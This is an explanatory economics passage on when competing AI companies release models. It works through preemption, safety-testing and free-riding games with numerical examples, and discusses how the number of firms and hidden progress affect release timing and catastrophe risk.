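The evidence on switching costs has changed quickly. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) looks at OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Between May and September 2025, closed models, whose weights are not public, processed about 80% of all tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). They cost $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well. Buyers' willingness to pay the higher price looks like strong loyalty, although some may have needed the extra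 performance.

By July 2026, however, closed models from the four leading US laboratories had 23% of the traffic, even though their total use was still growing. The two figures do not cover exactly the same models, but such a large drop is hard to reconcile with lasting lock-in. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, by editing a single line of code. A large company that has tested and integrated one model would probably take longer to switch.

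Consumers also seem willing to use more than one product. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82% of 170 active users had used at least two AI models in the past six months, and the average was nearly three. ChatGPT seems to have benefited from being early. It was the most widely used, and 18 of the 21 people who had switched to Gemini had previously used ChatGPT as their main model, though their switching also shows that users can leave the first product. The sample was small, and respondents were more interested in technology than the general public.

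Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, finds that many apps on OpenRouter also use several models at once, and that new models gain users quickly, then level off within weeks. Some releases mainly take customers from competing models, while others mainly attract new users. A company has less reason to fear being second if its rival's release mainly attracts new users.

The most detailed measurements come from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, which tracks revenue on OpenRouter from 2024 to 2026. A leading model version loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and newer versions from rivals take about four fifths of the share it loses in its first year. A version's share of use halves in nine weeks in programming but does not fall in translation.

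Companies keep their advantage longer than their individual models do. After a release puts a developer ahead, its capability lead takes about 12 to 17 months to halve, and its extra revenue doesn't measurably decline within a year because later versions continue to earn it. A head start can therefore be valuable, but only to a company that keeps releasing models. These figures don't isolate the value of being first, since the company that releases first often has the better model.

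In the same measurements, a version's share of revenue falls by about 23% a month on average over its first year, which may give companies another reason to release early. If a finished model loses its appeal just as fast while its company holds it back, a month's delay loses the company nearly a quarter of the share the model could have won, unless the company improves it in the meantime. The company would lose this share even if it gained nothing from being first, so an early release is not in itself evidence of preemption.

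## What if a released model may prove unsafe and rivals can learn from it?

In the races described so far, a company that waits gets a better model but learns nothing. In practice, it can use the time to test its model for dangerous faults and watch what happens to a rival that has already released. If the two companies' risks are correlated, a rival's disaster is also evidence that the company's own model is unsafe. The two-period game of Choi and colleagues includes both kinds of learning.

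### The order of moves

A chance move first makes each model safe or unsafe. Both companies then choose at the same time whether to release in the first period or wait. A release reveals the model's safety to everyone, while a company that waits runs a private test. In the second period, a company whose released model proved unsafe withdraws it, and a company that waited decides whether to release.

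Six numbers determine what the companies earn. The values in the last column are invented for a worked example.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | λ | chance that a model is unsafe | 0.4 |
| Liability | L | what an unsafe model costs its company, if a safe one earns 1 per period | 2 |
| Test precision | β | chance that the test finds the fault in an unsafe model | 1 |
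| Correlation | ρ | how closely the safety of the two models is linked, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| First-mover share | k | second-period market share of a company that released safely, and alone, in the first period | 0.8 |
| Weight | δ | importance of second-period profits relative to first-period ones | 1 |

A safe model always passes the test, and an unsafe one always causes harm in its first period on the market. If both companies release in the same period, each gets half of the profit or pays half of the liability.

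Correlation makes it more likely that the two models are both safe or both unsafe. The chance that both are safe is (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ), which is 0.48 in the example, compared with 0.36 if the risks were independent. The chance that only company 1's model is safe is λ(1 − λ)(1 − ρ) = 0.12, and the chance that only company 2's is safe is the same. The remaining 0.28 is the chance that both are unsafe.

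The companies never see the chance move, so backward induction needs an extra step. At each information set, a company works out how likely its model is to be unsafe, given what it has seen, then picks the move with the higher average profit.

### Two incentives to release early

A company that releases an untested model and has the market to itself earns an average of

E = (1 − λ) − λL = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2

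in the first period. Choi and colleagues show that if E were positive, both companies would release at once, and neither would regret it. The interesting case is the one in the example, where an early release loses money at first and can pay off only later.

With a perfect test, a company that waits never releases an unsafe model. Suppose its rival waits too. In the second period it gets half the market if both models are safe and the whole market if only its own is, so it earns 0.48 × 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.36. If it releases early instead, it loses 0.2 in the first period but keeps 80% of the market when both models are safe, and earns −0.2 + 0.48 × 0.8 + 0.12 = 0.304. The difference between the two is

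E + G, where G = δ × (chance that both are safe) × (k − ½) = 0.144.

The value of the head start, G, is smaller here than the first-period loss, so a company that expects its rival to wait should wait as well.

Now suppose the rival releases early. If the company also releases early, the two share the first-period loss, and the company earns −0.1 + 0.36 = 0.26. If it waits, it gets only 20% of the market when both models are safe and earns 0.48 × 0.2 + 0.12 = 0.216. The difference is now E/2 + G = 0.044, so the company should release. Choi and colleagues call the first difference the preemption incentive and the second the fear of missing out.

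| | Company 2 releases early | Company 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 releases early** | **0.26, 0.26** | 0.304, 0.216 |
| **Company 1 waits** | 0.216, 0.304 | **0.36, 0.36** |

Both bold cells are equilibria, and the companies earn less in the one where they release early. Each would release early if it thought its rival was more than 56% likely to do the same. They risk this outcome because they choose at the same time. If one company chose first and the other could see its choice, both would wait.

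A larger first-mover share removes the better equilibrium. At 95%, G rises to 0.216, which outweighs the whole first-period loss, and each company earns more by releasing early whatever its rival does. They still earn only 0.26 each instead of 0.36. In this example, neither company releases early if the share is below 71%, and both do if it is above 92%. Between these values, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

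When tests are perfect, higher correlation also favors early release. It makes it more likely that both models are safe, so each company is more likely to face a competitor in the second period and a head start is worth more. With a first-mover share of 90%, early release is the better choice whatever the other company does once the correlation exceeds 0.58.

The fear of missing out depends heavily on the assumption that two companies on the market each pay half the liability. This is reasonable for harm that grows with use, such as bad medical advice, because a company with half the customers does half the damage, but much less so for a single catastrophe, such as a stolen model or an engineered virus. If an unsafe release cost its company the full 2 whatever its market share, two companies releasing together would each earn −0.14, and the race to the bottom would disappear. At a first-mover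 share of 80%, both would wait, and at 95%, one would release early and the other would hold back.

### When tests miss some faults

In this game, releasing a model always reveals whether it is safe. A company with no rival would earn 0.4 by releasing at once, because it makes 0.6 on average in each of the two periods and pays 0.8 in liability. If it waits and tests, it earns 0.6 − 0.8(1 − β), where β is the share of faults the test finds, so it should wait only if the test finds more than 75% of them. With a worse test, too many unsafe models would get through and do the same damage one period later.

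With two companies, each can learn about its model's risk from its own test and from its rival's release. Suppose the test finds 80% of faults. A company whose model passes lowers its estimate of the risk from 40% to 12%. If its rival has released a model that proved safe, the estimate falls further, to 5%, but if the rival's model proved unsafe, it rises to 32%. A company with this liability breaks even at a risk of 33%, so it would still release. If the test found 75% of faults, the estimate after a rival's failure would be 37%, and the company would not release.

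The formulas of Choi and colleagues give the following payoffs for the example at three levels of test precision:

| Faults found | Both release early | Both wait | One releases: early / late | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.30 / 0.09 | both release early |
| 90% | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.30 / 0.16 | both release early |
| 100% | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.22 | both release early, or both wait |

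When the test finds 80% of faults, both companies release early, which also earns them the most. At 90%, they still release early, but they would earn more if both waited, so the better test has created a race to the bottom. This race is the only equilibrium when the test finds between about 86% and 92% of faults. Above 92%, both companies waiting is again an equilibrium. A better test therefore helps only if it is good enough to make each company want to wait when its rival does.

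Two companies need a better test than one company does to make waiting worthwhile (86% instead of 75%), because there are two unsafe models that the tests might miss. When the models' faults are correlated, a company alone on the market in the second period is also more likely to have a fault that its own test missed, because its rival's test probably found one.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

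The opposite failure is that too few companies release early. This happens when both companies could learn what they need to know from one release, so each would like the other to take the risk.

The risk and liability stay the same, but the two models are now either both safe or both unsafe, so the correlation is 1. The test finds 80% of faults, and releasing first gives little advantage because the first company's share is only 55%.

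| | Company 2 releases early | Company 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 releases early** | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.13, 0.27 |
| **Company 1 waits** | 0.27, 0.13 | **0.156, 0.156** |

Each company does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. Yet if exactly one of them released, their combined payoff would be 0.40 instead of 0.312. The company that released would bear the first-period loss alone, while its rival would get the benefit of a perfect safety test.

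A slightly larger reward for going first solves the problem. If the first mover's share is 60%, a company that releases alone earns 0.16, just above the 0.156 from waiting, so in equilibrium one company releases and the other learns from it. First-mover advantage can therefore be useful when tests are poor, even though it causes a race to the bottom when they are good.

*Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant* (Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. In its model, two firms privately investigate whether a new market is profitable, and each sees when the other enters but not how well it does. An early entry reveals little because the firm has had little time to learn, so at first each firm wants to enter before its rival. A later entry shows that the firm has investigated for a long time and found nothing wrong, so its rival follows at once, and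 each firm therefore prefers to let the other go first. Between these two phases, neither firm enters for a period.

The first entry comes too early to maximize the firms' joint profit if it happens in the first phase, and tends to come too late otherwise. Chen and colleagues also find that customers' reluctance to switch can improve the timing, because it rewards the firm whose entry the other learns from.

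Their version of learning may be closer to AI in one respect, because real companies test their models before releasing them. A launch therefore suggests that the company's tests found nothing serious enough to stop it, and rivals can learn this on the day of the launch. In Choi and colleagues' game, no company has tested anything when it first chooses, so rivals learn nothing from the decision to release, only from the outcome.

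The switch from racing to waiting can be sudden. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) describes a version of the two-firm adoption game in which the technology may turn out to be worthless, and the first adoption reveals whether it is. If the probability of success is above a certain threshold, the firms preempt each other as before. Below it, following is better than leading, so the firms stop racing. A slight fall in the probability of success can therefore make both firms better off, since they no longer waste profits on adopting early.

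There is some evidence that going first is often a disadvantage. Hoppe cites studies of 50 markets by Golder and Tellis, which included failed pioneers that earlier research had left out. Almost half of the pioneers failed, and later entrants did better on average. These figures don't show why the pioneers failed, or whether later entrants waited on purpose to learn from them.

Learning from others can reduce total investment as well as delay it. In *Who goes first?*, Wagner (2018) finds this in a game where some players are better informed than others and all can wait to see how earlier investments turn out. The players together invest too little when the differences in information are moderate.

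### How the outcome changes with risk, correlation and testing

The table covers perfect correlation, the easiest case to map, and assumes a liability of 2, equal weight on both periods and a first-mover share of 70%. "Best" means the highest combined profit for the two companies.

| Outcome in the first period | Test finds 75% of faults | Test finds 95% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Both release, which is best | risk below 41% | risk below 36% |
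| One releases, which is just as good | 41% to 43% | never |
| Neither releases, though a release would be best | 43% to 47% | never |
| Both release, though waiting would be best | never | 36% to 39% |
| Either both release or neither does; waiting is best | never | 39% to 41% |
| Neither releases, which is best | above 47% | above 41% |

The companies may release too little with the weaker test and too early with the stronger one. If both periods have equal weight, the formulas give a threshold between these two problems at a test precision of 1/√(2k), where k is the first-mover share. The threshold is 95% for a share of 55%, 85% for a share of 70%, and 79% for a share of 80%. The bands where the companies release too little or too early are only a few percentage points wide, so competition does them no harm in most of this map.

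Choi and colleagues draw their general map, with imperfect correlation, for a liability of 1. The companies then have a reason to wait only if the risk is above 50%. With a first-mover share of 80%, their conditions give three regimes:

- **Race to the bottom:** risk between 50% and about 62%.
- **Too few early releases:** risk between about 62% and 73%.
- **No distortion:** risk above 73%, where neither company releases early and neither should.

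The problem a regime is named for occurs at only some combinations of correlation and test precision. The map assumes that companies play the better equilibrium when there are two. If fear of missing out can push them into the worse one, races to the bottom cover much more of the map and appear even in the second regime.

If the risk is below two thirds, a larger first-mover share moves the companies from releasing too little towards racing. Higher correlation makes the race more likely in the first regime, but in the second it mostly makes free-riding more likely, because a rival's release then reveals more about a company's own model.

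Better tests have no consistent effect, as the worked example showed, unless the first-mover advantage is very strong. At a risk of 52%, for example, both companies release early if the first-mover share is above 67%, however good their tests are. Better tests then only increase the profit they lose by not waiting.

Waiting can also benefit a company when the two risks are unrelated and it can learn nothing from its rival's release. In the second regime, a rival that releases early will probably fail and withdraw, leaving the whole market to the company that waited. Choi and colleagues call this free-riding on the rival's exit.

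These comparisons concern the companies' profits, and the public may prefer a different outcome. In the example with perfect correlation, where each company waited for the other, an early release would have raised combined profits. But it would have been bad for society if the harm from an unsafe model were more than about 2.3 times the one-period benefit of a safe model to the companies and their customers. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that when the harm is large enough and the two periods count equally, society does best if neither company releases early. For catastrophic risks, society may therefore be better off with fewer early releases than would maximize the companies' combined profits.

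### Withdrawal and other assumptions

The race in the main example depends on companies being able to withdraw an unsafe model. If customers had downloaded the model, for example, it could stay in use and cost its company another 2 in the second period. Two companies releasing together would then each earn −0.2, while a company that waits never loses money if the test is perfect. Both would therefore wait, even if the first-mover share were 95%. The option to withdraw limits the damage from each unsafe release, but it also makes early release more attractive. This calculation applies only to companies that expect to pay for the later harm, which excludes any company that the first disaster would bankrupt.

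The companies must also notice the harm in time. In the game, one period on the market reveals whether a release is safe. Some faults show up within days, but others may stay hidden until someone learns to exploit them, or until businesses rely on the released model for more important work. By then a rival may have taken the absence of accidents as proof of safety and released a model with the same fault.

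A company's rivals may not know that its model has failed, even when the company does. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) covers games in which players see each other's experiments but not the results. A player may then keep experimenting to convince the other that its results are good, so that the other will experiment too. In equilibrium, players experiment enough and may experiment too much. Hiding the results of a release could therefore turn a shortage of early releases into an excess.

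Test results may also become public. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a programme to help defenders fix the vulnerabilities. In the game above, news that a rival's test had found a fault would raise a company's estimate of its own risk from 40% to 70% and discourage it from releasing.

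But a warning can also reveal that the company giving it is ahead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this effect. One laboratory decides whether to publish proof of a dangerous capability, and its rival then decides whether to speed up its next research project. The model therefore concerns development, not release. The rival learns from the proof that the danger is real, which makes rushing less attractive, but it also suspects that it has fallen behind.

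Suppose that 60% of laboratories with such a finding are ahead, and that the rival speeds up only if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is ahead is at least 50%. Publishing raises the laboratory's payoff by 1, before reporting costs. If the rival speeds up, the laboratory's payoff falls by 2 if it is ahead and by 1 if it is not. In equilibrium, laboratories that are ahead publish two thirds as often as the others, and the rival speeds up after one in four warnings. Ding also proves that if a laboratory's only reward for publishing is a lower risk of a shared accident, its warnings reduce that risk on average, even though they sometimes speed up the rival. The Anthropic case cannot confirm this, because public records do not show whether the announcement changed any rival's schedule.

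The same case shows that companies have more options than releasing to everyone or testing in private. *The Oracle's Gambit* favours giving defenders access first, with a head start that balances the added protection against what the laboratory loses by delaying the general release. More broadly, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that when society can learn about a technology's risks over time, it should adopt the technology gradually. A limited release would let a company learn about its model while exposing fewer people to it. Rivals would also learn from the release, so the temptation to free-ride would remain.

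Choi and colleagues also assume that competition divides the market without lowering prices. When they let competition reduce profits slightly, the region where a race to the bottom is the only equilibrium grows, because companies lose more by being on the market together in both periods.

Finally, the game has only two companies. With more, each release could inform several rivals, and each company could hope that someone else will go first. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) shows that players who can learn from each other's experiments free-ride more as their number grows. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, find that once there are many players, adding more only increases the number who delay. Neither model includes a first-mover advantage, and more rivals also mean more companies that might get to the market first.

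## Do more companies mean earlier releases?

Suppose a third company joins the three-date race without safety risks. A model is still worth 40 at date 1, 80 at date 2 and 100 at date 3. The first company to release gets 70% of its model's value, and the other two each get 15% of theirs. Companies that tie split the shares for the places they occupy equally, so two that release first together get 42.5% each, and three that release together get a third each. With only two companies, both released at date 2.

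At date 3, every remaining company releases. Each earns 33.3 if nobody released earlier, and a follower earns 15. If nobody has released by date 2, releasing is the better move whatever the rivals do, so all three release and earn 26.7 each. A company at date 1 therefore faces these payoffs:

| Rivals that release at date 1 | Payoff from releasing | Payoff from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28 | 26.7 |
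| one | 17 | 15 |
| two | 13.3 | 15 |

A company wants to release at date 1 unless both rivals do. In equilibrium, two companies release at date 1 and earn 17 each, while the third waits until date 3 and earns 15. If all three waited until date 3, each would earn 33.3. Adding a third company moves the first release from date 2 to date 1, when the model is worth half as much.

Any of the three companies could be the one that waits. If they all use the same strategy, each releases at date 1 with probability of about 0.73 and earns 15.9 on average. All three then release together 39% of the time, which is worse for each of them than following.

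A fixed order of moves determines which company waits. Company 3, which moves last, releases at date 1 unless the other two already have. If either of them waited, company 3 would release instead, so both release and company 3 waits, which makes moving last a disadvantage here.

The first release shifts to date 1 only if the first company's share is above two thirds. A company that releases alone at date 1 earns 40 times its share, which at two thirds is 26.7, the same as it would earn by waiting. If the third company's arrival cut the first company's share to 60%, with 20% for each of the others, all three would release at date 2, as two companies did. If it cut that share to 40%, with 30% for each of the others, all three would wait until date 3. A third company can therefore make the first release earlier or later, depending on whose customers it takes.

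### When the leader keeps its share

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* states a general result: the more firms there are, the earlier the first release. The leader keeps 70% of its model's value however many rivals it has, and the N − 1 followers split the other 30% equally. The followers have no reason to race each other, because coming second is worth no more than coming last, so they all release at 2.40, the date a company would choose alone. The first release comes when leading pays the same as following:

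0.7e^(−0.1t)(1 − e^(−t)) = 0.715 × 0.3/(N − 1).

Solving this for different numbers of companies gives the dates below. The harm column uses the preprint's measure, the square of the gap between the model's quality and the maximum of 1.

| Companies | First release | Quality of first model | Harm from first model | Payoff of each company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
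| 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

If the model's unit of time is a year, adding companies moves the first release from four and a half months after the start to two months, and then to one. The preprint calls this a "concentration paradox" because a market with fewer AI developers would be safer, but competition authorities usually want more developers.

This result assumes that new companies take customers only from other followers. The leader's share is 7/3 of a follower's with two companies, 14/3 with three, and 28/3 with five. The reward for being first grows relative to the reward for following only because each follower's share shrinks.

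If the leader instead always has seven customers for every three that each follower has, the shares are 54%, 23% and 23% with three companies, and the leader's share is 37% with five. The number of companies cancels out of the equation, so the first release stays at 0.38. If extra rivals weakened the leader's advantage further, the first release would come later. The fall in the leading US laboratories' share of traffic on OpenRouter suggests that newcomers take customers from leaders, so the assumption of a fixed 70% share is probably too strong.

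Slower releases also may not be better overall. In the monthly two-developer game in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, a cartel that maximized the developers' joint profit would release less often than competing developers do. A planner would release more often than the competitors, whatever a release costs, so a merger would slow releases that are already too infrequent by that model's standard.

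### When coming second is worth a race

If every company after the first does equally well, companies race only to be first. In many markets, however, the second company to arrive does better than the third because it faces less competition for a while. The race for second place can delay the first release.

Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler solve this case for any number of firms. In their adoption model, the cost of entry falls over time. Income depends only on the number of firms in the market, so the leader's advantage ends when a second firm enters.

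Their solution for releases works backwards from the last company to release. Let π(j) be a company's income when j companies are in the market, and let Tⱼ be the release date a company would choose if it had no rivals and expected to earn π(j) forever.

1. The last of the N companies releases at T_N.
2. For each earlier place j, compare Tⱼ with the date of the next release. If the next release comes at or before Tⱼ, company j releases together with the next one.
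3. Otherwise company j releases earlier than the next one, at the date when the extra cost of going early equals the extra income it earns before the next release.

The second step produces bunching. Before Tⱼ, a company that waits saves more in costs than it loses in income. If a rival will arrive that soon anyway, a short period with less competition is not worth the cost of arriving sooner.

In equilibrium, every company earns what the last one to release earns. If no company randomises, the equilibrium outcome is unique except for which company takes which place. The model's lottery rule prevents accidental ties, so companies release at the same time only when each of them wants to.

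The table applies this procedure to a release cost that starts at 20,000 and falls by about 21% a year, with a discount rate of 10%. The cost and the incomes in the first two rows come from the paper's examples, while the incomes in the last row are invented.

| Yearly income with one, two and three companies | First release with two companies | Releases with three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 440, 240, 150 | year 9.6 | years 10.5, 12.4 and 15.9 |
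| 440, 300, 150 | year 10.1 | two in year 11.0, one in year 15.9 |
| 440, 430, 150 | year 11.3 | two in year 8.8, one in year 15.9 |

A company with no rivals would release in year 11.4. In the first row, a second company brings this forward to year 9.6, but a third pushes it back to 10.5. With three companies, the two that have not yet released race for second place, so the second release comes earlier than it would with two. The first company then has less time alone on the market, which makes being first worth less.

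In the second row, the race for second place is so intense that being first is not worth any extra cost, and two companies release together. They still release later than the first company does in a market of two. Despite this delay, each company earns 216 over its lifetime in a market of three, compared with 577 in a market of two.

The third company brings the first release forward only in the last row. In that row, a second company hardly reduces the first one's income, so two companies have little reason to race. A third company cuts income by almost two thirds, and every company rushes to avoid coming last. The result resembles the three-date example, in which two companies released at date 1 and the third held back.

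An AI market seems unlikely to look like this, where a second company barely hurts the first but a third hurts it badly. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2013), in *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game*, rule out this pattern for a standard type of market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total. There, adding competitors beyond the second never makes the first entry earlier. All entries except the first come earlier than would be best for society.

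The bunching result extends to larger groups. If the income with j companies in the market is close enough to the income with j − k, k + 1 companies release together. Groups can form anywhere in the sequence except at the end. Preemption alone can produce simultaneous launches, so such launches do not show that companies copy each other or misjudge their rivals' plans.

All this assumes that the market eventually has room for everyone. If it does not, companies compete for the last profitable place by releasing earlier and earlier, until nobody makes a profit. Suppose only one company could ever make a profit, with the same income of 440 and the same costs. It would release in year 11.4 if it had no potential rivals, but in year 6.3 if it had even one. More rivals would not make the release any earlier, because the profit would already be zero.

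### The accordion effect

*Investment in Oligopoly under Uncertainty* (Bouis, Huisman and Kort, 2006) finds the same pattern when demand rises and falls at random. Each firm can enter a market once, at a fixed cost, and does so when demand first reaches a threshold. Demand tends to grow in the paper's examples, so a higher threshold usually means later entry.

Anything that makes the third firm enter later gives the second firm more time in a market of two. The second firm therefore enters earlier, and the first enters later because it would have less time alone in the market. The gap between the first two entries shrinks, while the gap between the second and third grows. With more firms, delays and advances keep alternating, so a change in later profits that delays the first, third and fifth entries brings the second and fourth forward.

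Adding firms also has an alternating effect. In the paper's numerical example, a single firm enters when demand reaches 2.21. The threshold for the first entry is 1.40 with two firms, 1.51 with three, 1.47 with four and 1.49 with five, and it stays close to 1.48 as more firms are added. The largest change comes from adding the first rival. Having three rivals instead of two lowers the threshold by less than 3%.

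Adding firms can remove almost all of the first entrant's expected profit at the moment of entry, even when it hardly changes the entry date. With an entry cost of 10, that profit is 7.6 for a single firm, 0.20 for the first of two, and 0.04 for the first of three.

Bouis and colleagues prove that if three firms enter one after another, the first always enters later than it would in a market of two but earlier than it would alone. If the first two enter together, they can enter earlier than the first firm would in a market of two, as in the last row of the table above.

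Greater uncertainty about demand makes joint entry more likely, because it gives every firm a reason to wait, which weakens the rush to be first. But joint entry never happens if a second firm reduces the first firm's earnings enough. For example, suppose a firm earns 10 when alone in the market and 2 when it has two competitors. If it earns less than 4.97 with one competitor, the first two firms enter at different times, however uncertain demand is.

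These results contradict the preprint's claim about AI because the reward for being first is different. In the preprint, the leader keeps its extra share permanently, while in the two entry models the leader's advantage lasts only until the next company arrives. The preprint's model better describes an AI company that locks in its early customers, and the entry models better describe one whose customers switch within weeks.

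### Development speed and safety spending

More companies could increase the danger even without releasing earlier, because each might spend less on safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and spending on safety lowers the risk of disaster if it does. The game is static, so it has no release dates and firms cannot respond to a rival's progress.

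When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Development becomes faster overall, and a firm's success is more likely to be followed by a disaster. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though success has a negative expected value for them.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a company if there is no disaster, a disaster costs every company 30, and the risk of disaster is 30%. The winner then expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so every company would prefer that nobody built the system. But if a rival builds it, a company that did not win expects −0.3 × 30 = −9, so it would rather be the winner. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. The expected value of winning turns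 negative when the risk exceeds 25%. Since more firms mean less safety spending and more risk, adding firms can be enough to push the risk above that level.

Extra resources always speed up development. They also increase the risk in a market above the critical size, but in a market with few firms they can reduce it, because firms spend some of them on safety.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attaches numbers to a similar effect. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to put into research while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, which lowers a common hazard, a risk of disaster that would end every company's profits. A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

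N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with N because each company takes into account only 1/N of the hazard that its own speed adds. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from, even though π itself falls.

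| Companies | Required hazard reduction per month of delay | Computing power for research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan takes the length and the risk in the row for three companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes the 50% and chooses κ to fit, so this row is not a finding. The other rows show what the model implies if that scenario is right.

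They also assume that an extra company adds no danger by itself, so four companies researching at a given pace create the same total hazard as three. If each company instead brings its own fixed hazard, the required reduction is highest with three companies, and adding a fourth slows each one down a little. Total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for up to five companies, because more companies are creating danger.

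Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion, although he co-authored the earlier model in which more firms increase the risk. In that model, each player chooses how much to restrict its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger, which helps the player win a contest, but they may also trigger a catastrophe that hits everyone. The risk depends only on the least cautious player, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues it depends on the winner.

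The risk of catastrophe is highest with two players, provided that none of them values winning more than it fears catastrophe. Suppose that each player would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe for a 10% chance of winning, and that a technology 1% stronger than a rival's has 35% better odds of beating it. If the risk rises in proportion to how much restrictions are loosened, the formula for the safest equilibrium gives a 42% risk of catastrophe with two players, 39% with three, 32% with five and 21% with ten, while a single developer would take no risk.

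When a company has many rivals, slightly stronger technology is less likely to determine whether it wins, so it gains less by cutting corners. Its loss from a catastrophe stays almost the same, because a company that is destroyed loses no less when others are destroyed too. In Gan's main calculation, by contrast, each company's contribution to the danger shrinks as others join. Adding companies is therefore more likely to make each one reckless when each contributes a small part of the total risk than when a single careless company can cause the whole disaster.

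Polborn's result applies to the safest equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which nobody uses any restrictions, since one player's restrictions are pointless if the others use none. If the players choose in turn and see earlier choices, only the safest equilibrium remains.

The result also holds the players' attitudes constant. In equilibrium, all players adopt the same restrictions, and the player who most wants to win determines how strict these can be. If the third player in the example wanted to win twice as much as the first two, the risk would rise from 42% to 56% instead of falling to 39%. Whether an extra company makes the race safer or more dangerous can therefore depend on how cautious it is compared with the others.

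## What if companies cannot see how far their rivals have got?

In most of the earlier games, the companies knew which rivals had a model to release. Real AI companies often don't know this, because the training, testing and internal use that come before a public launch are mostly hidden.

*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, as saying that the model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. Sottiaux added that it had raised productivity so much that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux has an interest in praising OpenAI's own model, but the remark supports the earlier point that a company can gain from a model without selling it.

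Some companies may also have models they are afraid to sell. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports such fears at both companies, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, assumes there is a gap between internal and public models and wants the companies to close it. None of these accounts measures the gap in months, and rivals probably can't measure it either. When a company releases nothing, its rivals must also consider that it may have a model it thinks is too dangerous to sell. Secrecy also makes companies slow to discover that a rival has stopped developing, which matters if they want to hold back together.

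### One information set, many possibilities

Chance moves in the tree already determine when a company's training run succeeds. At date 3, a rival that has not released may have had a working model since date 1, 2 or 3, or may still have none. If progress were public, these four cases would be separate decision points for a competing company. When progress is hidden, all four belong to one information set, so the company must make the same move at each. With four rivals that have not released, the set contains at least 4⁴ = 256 points.

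The company's best move may differ between points in its information set, so it needs a belief, which assigns a probability to each point. Subgame perfection is little help, because the whole tree may be the only subgame as long as the chance moves stay hidden.

The usual replacement is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It consists of a strategy for each company and a belief at each information set, and it has two conditions:

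1. At every information set, a company's strategy gives it the highest expected payoff, given its belief and the other companies' strategies.
2. Wherever the strategies can lead, beliefs follow from the chance moves and the strategies by Bayes' rule.

Suppose that a rival has a working model with probability 60%, and that half of the companies with a model would hold it back at this date. If the rival releases nothing, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it has a model:

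(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) = 43%.

If every company with a model would have released it, the probability that a silent rival has one would be zero. If none would have, it would still be 60%. What a company learns from silence therefore depends on its rival's strategy, which in turn depends on how the company will interpret silence, so beliefs and strategies have to be solved for together. The equilibrium definition places few limits on beliefs after moves that no company's strategy calls for, and stricter versions add rules for them.

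### A rival that may not be ready

In this version of the two-company race with three dates, everyone knows that company 1 has a working model, but only company 2 knows whether its own training run finishes before date 1 or after date 3. The model values (40, 80 and 100) and market shares (70% for the first company to release, 30% for the second, half each in a tie) stay the same.

Nobody releases at date 1, because waiting still earns a company more whatever its rival does. Silence at date 1 therefore tells company 1 nothing. At date 2, company 2 releases if it can, since this earns it more whatever company 1 does. Company 1 faces these payoffs:

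| | Company 2 has a model | Company 2 has none |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 releases at date 2** | 40 | 56 |
| **Company 1 waits until date 3** | 30 | 70 |

Let q be company 1's belief that its rival has a model. Releasing is better if

40q + 56(1 − q) > 30q + 70(1 − q),

which means that q is above 7/12, or about 58%. Below this, company 1 waits.

Company 1's decision depends on how likely its rival is to release a model, and having a model is only one condition for releasing it. If company 1 is 90% sure that its rival has a model but thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival considers it too unsafe to sell, company 1 puts the probability of a release at 45% and waits.

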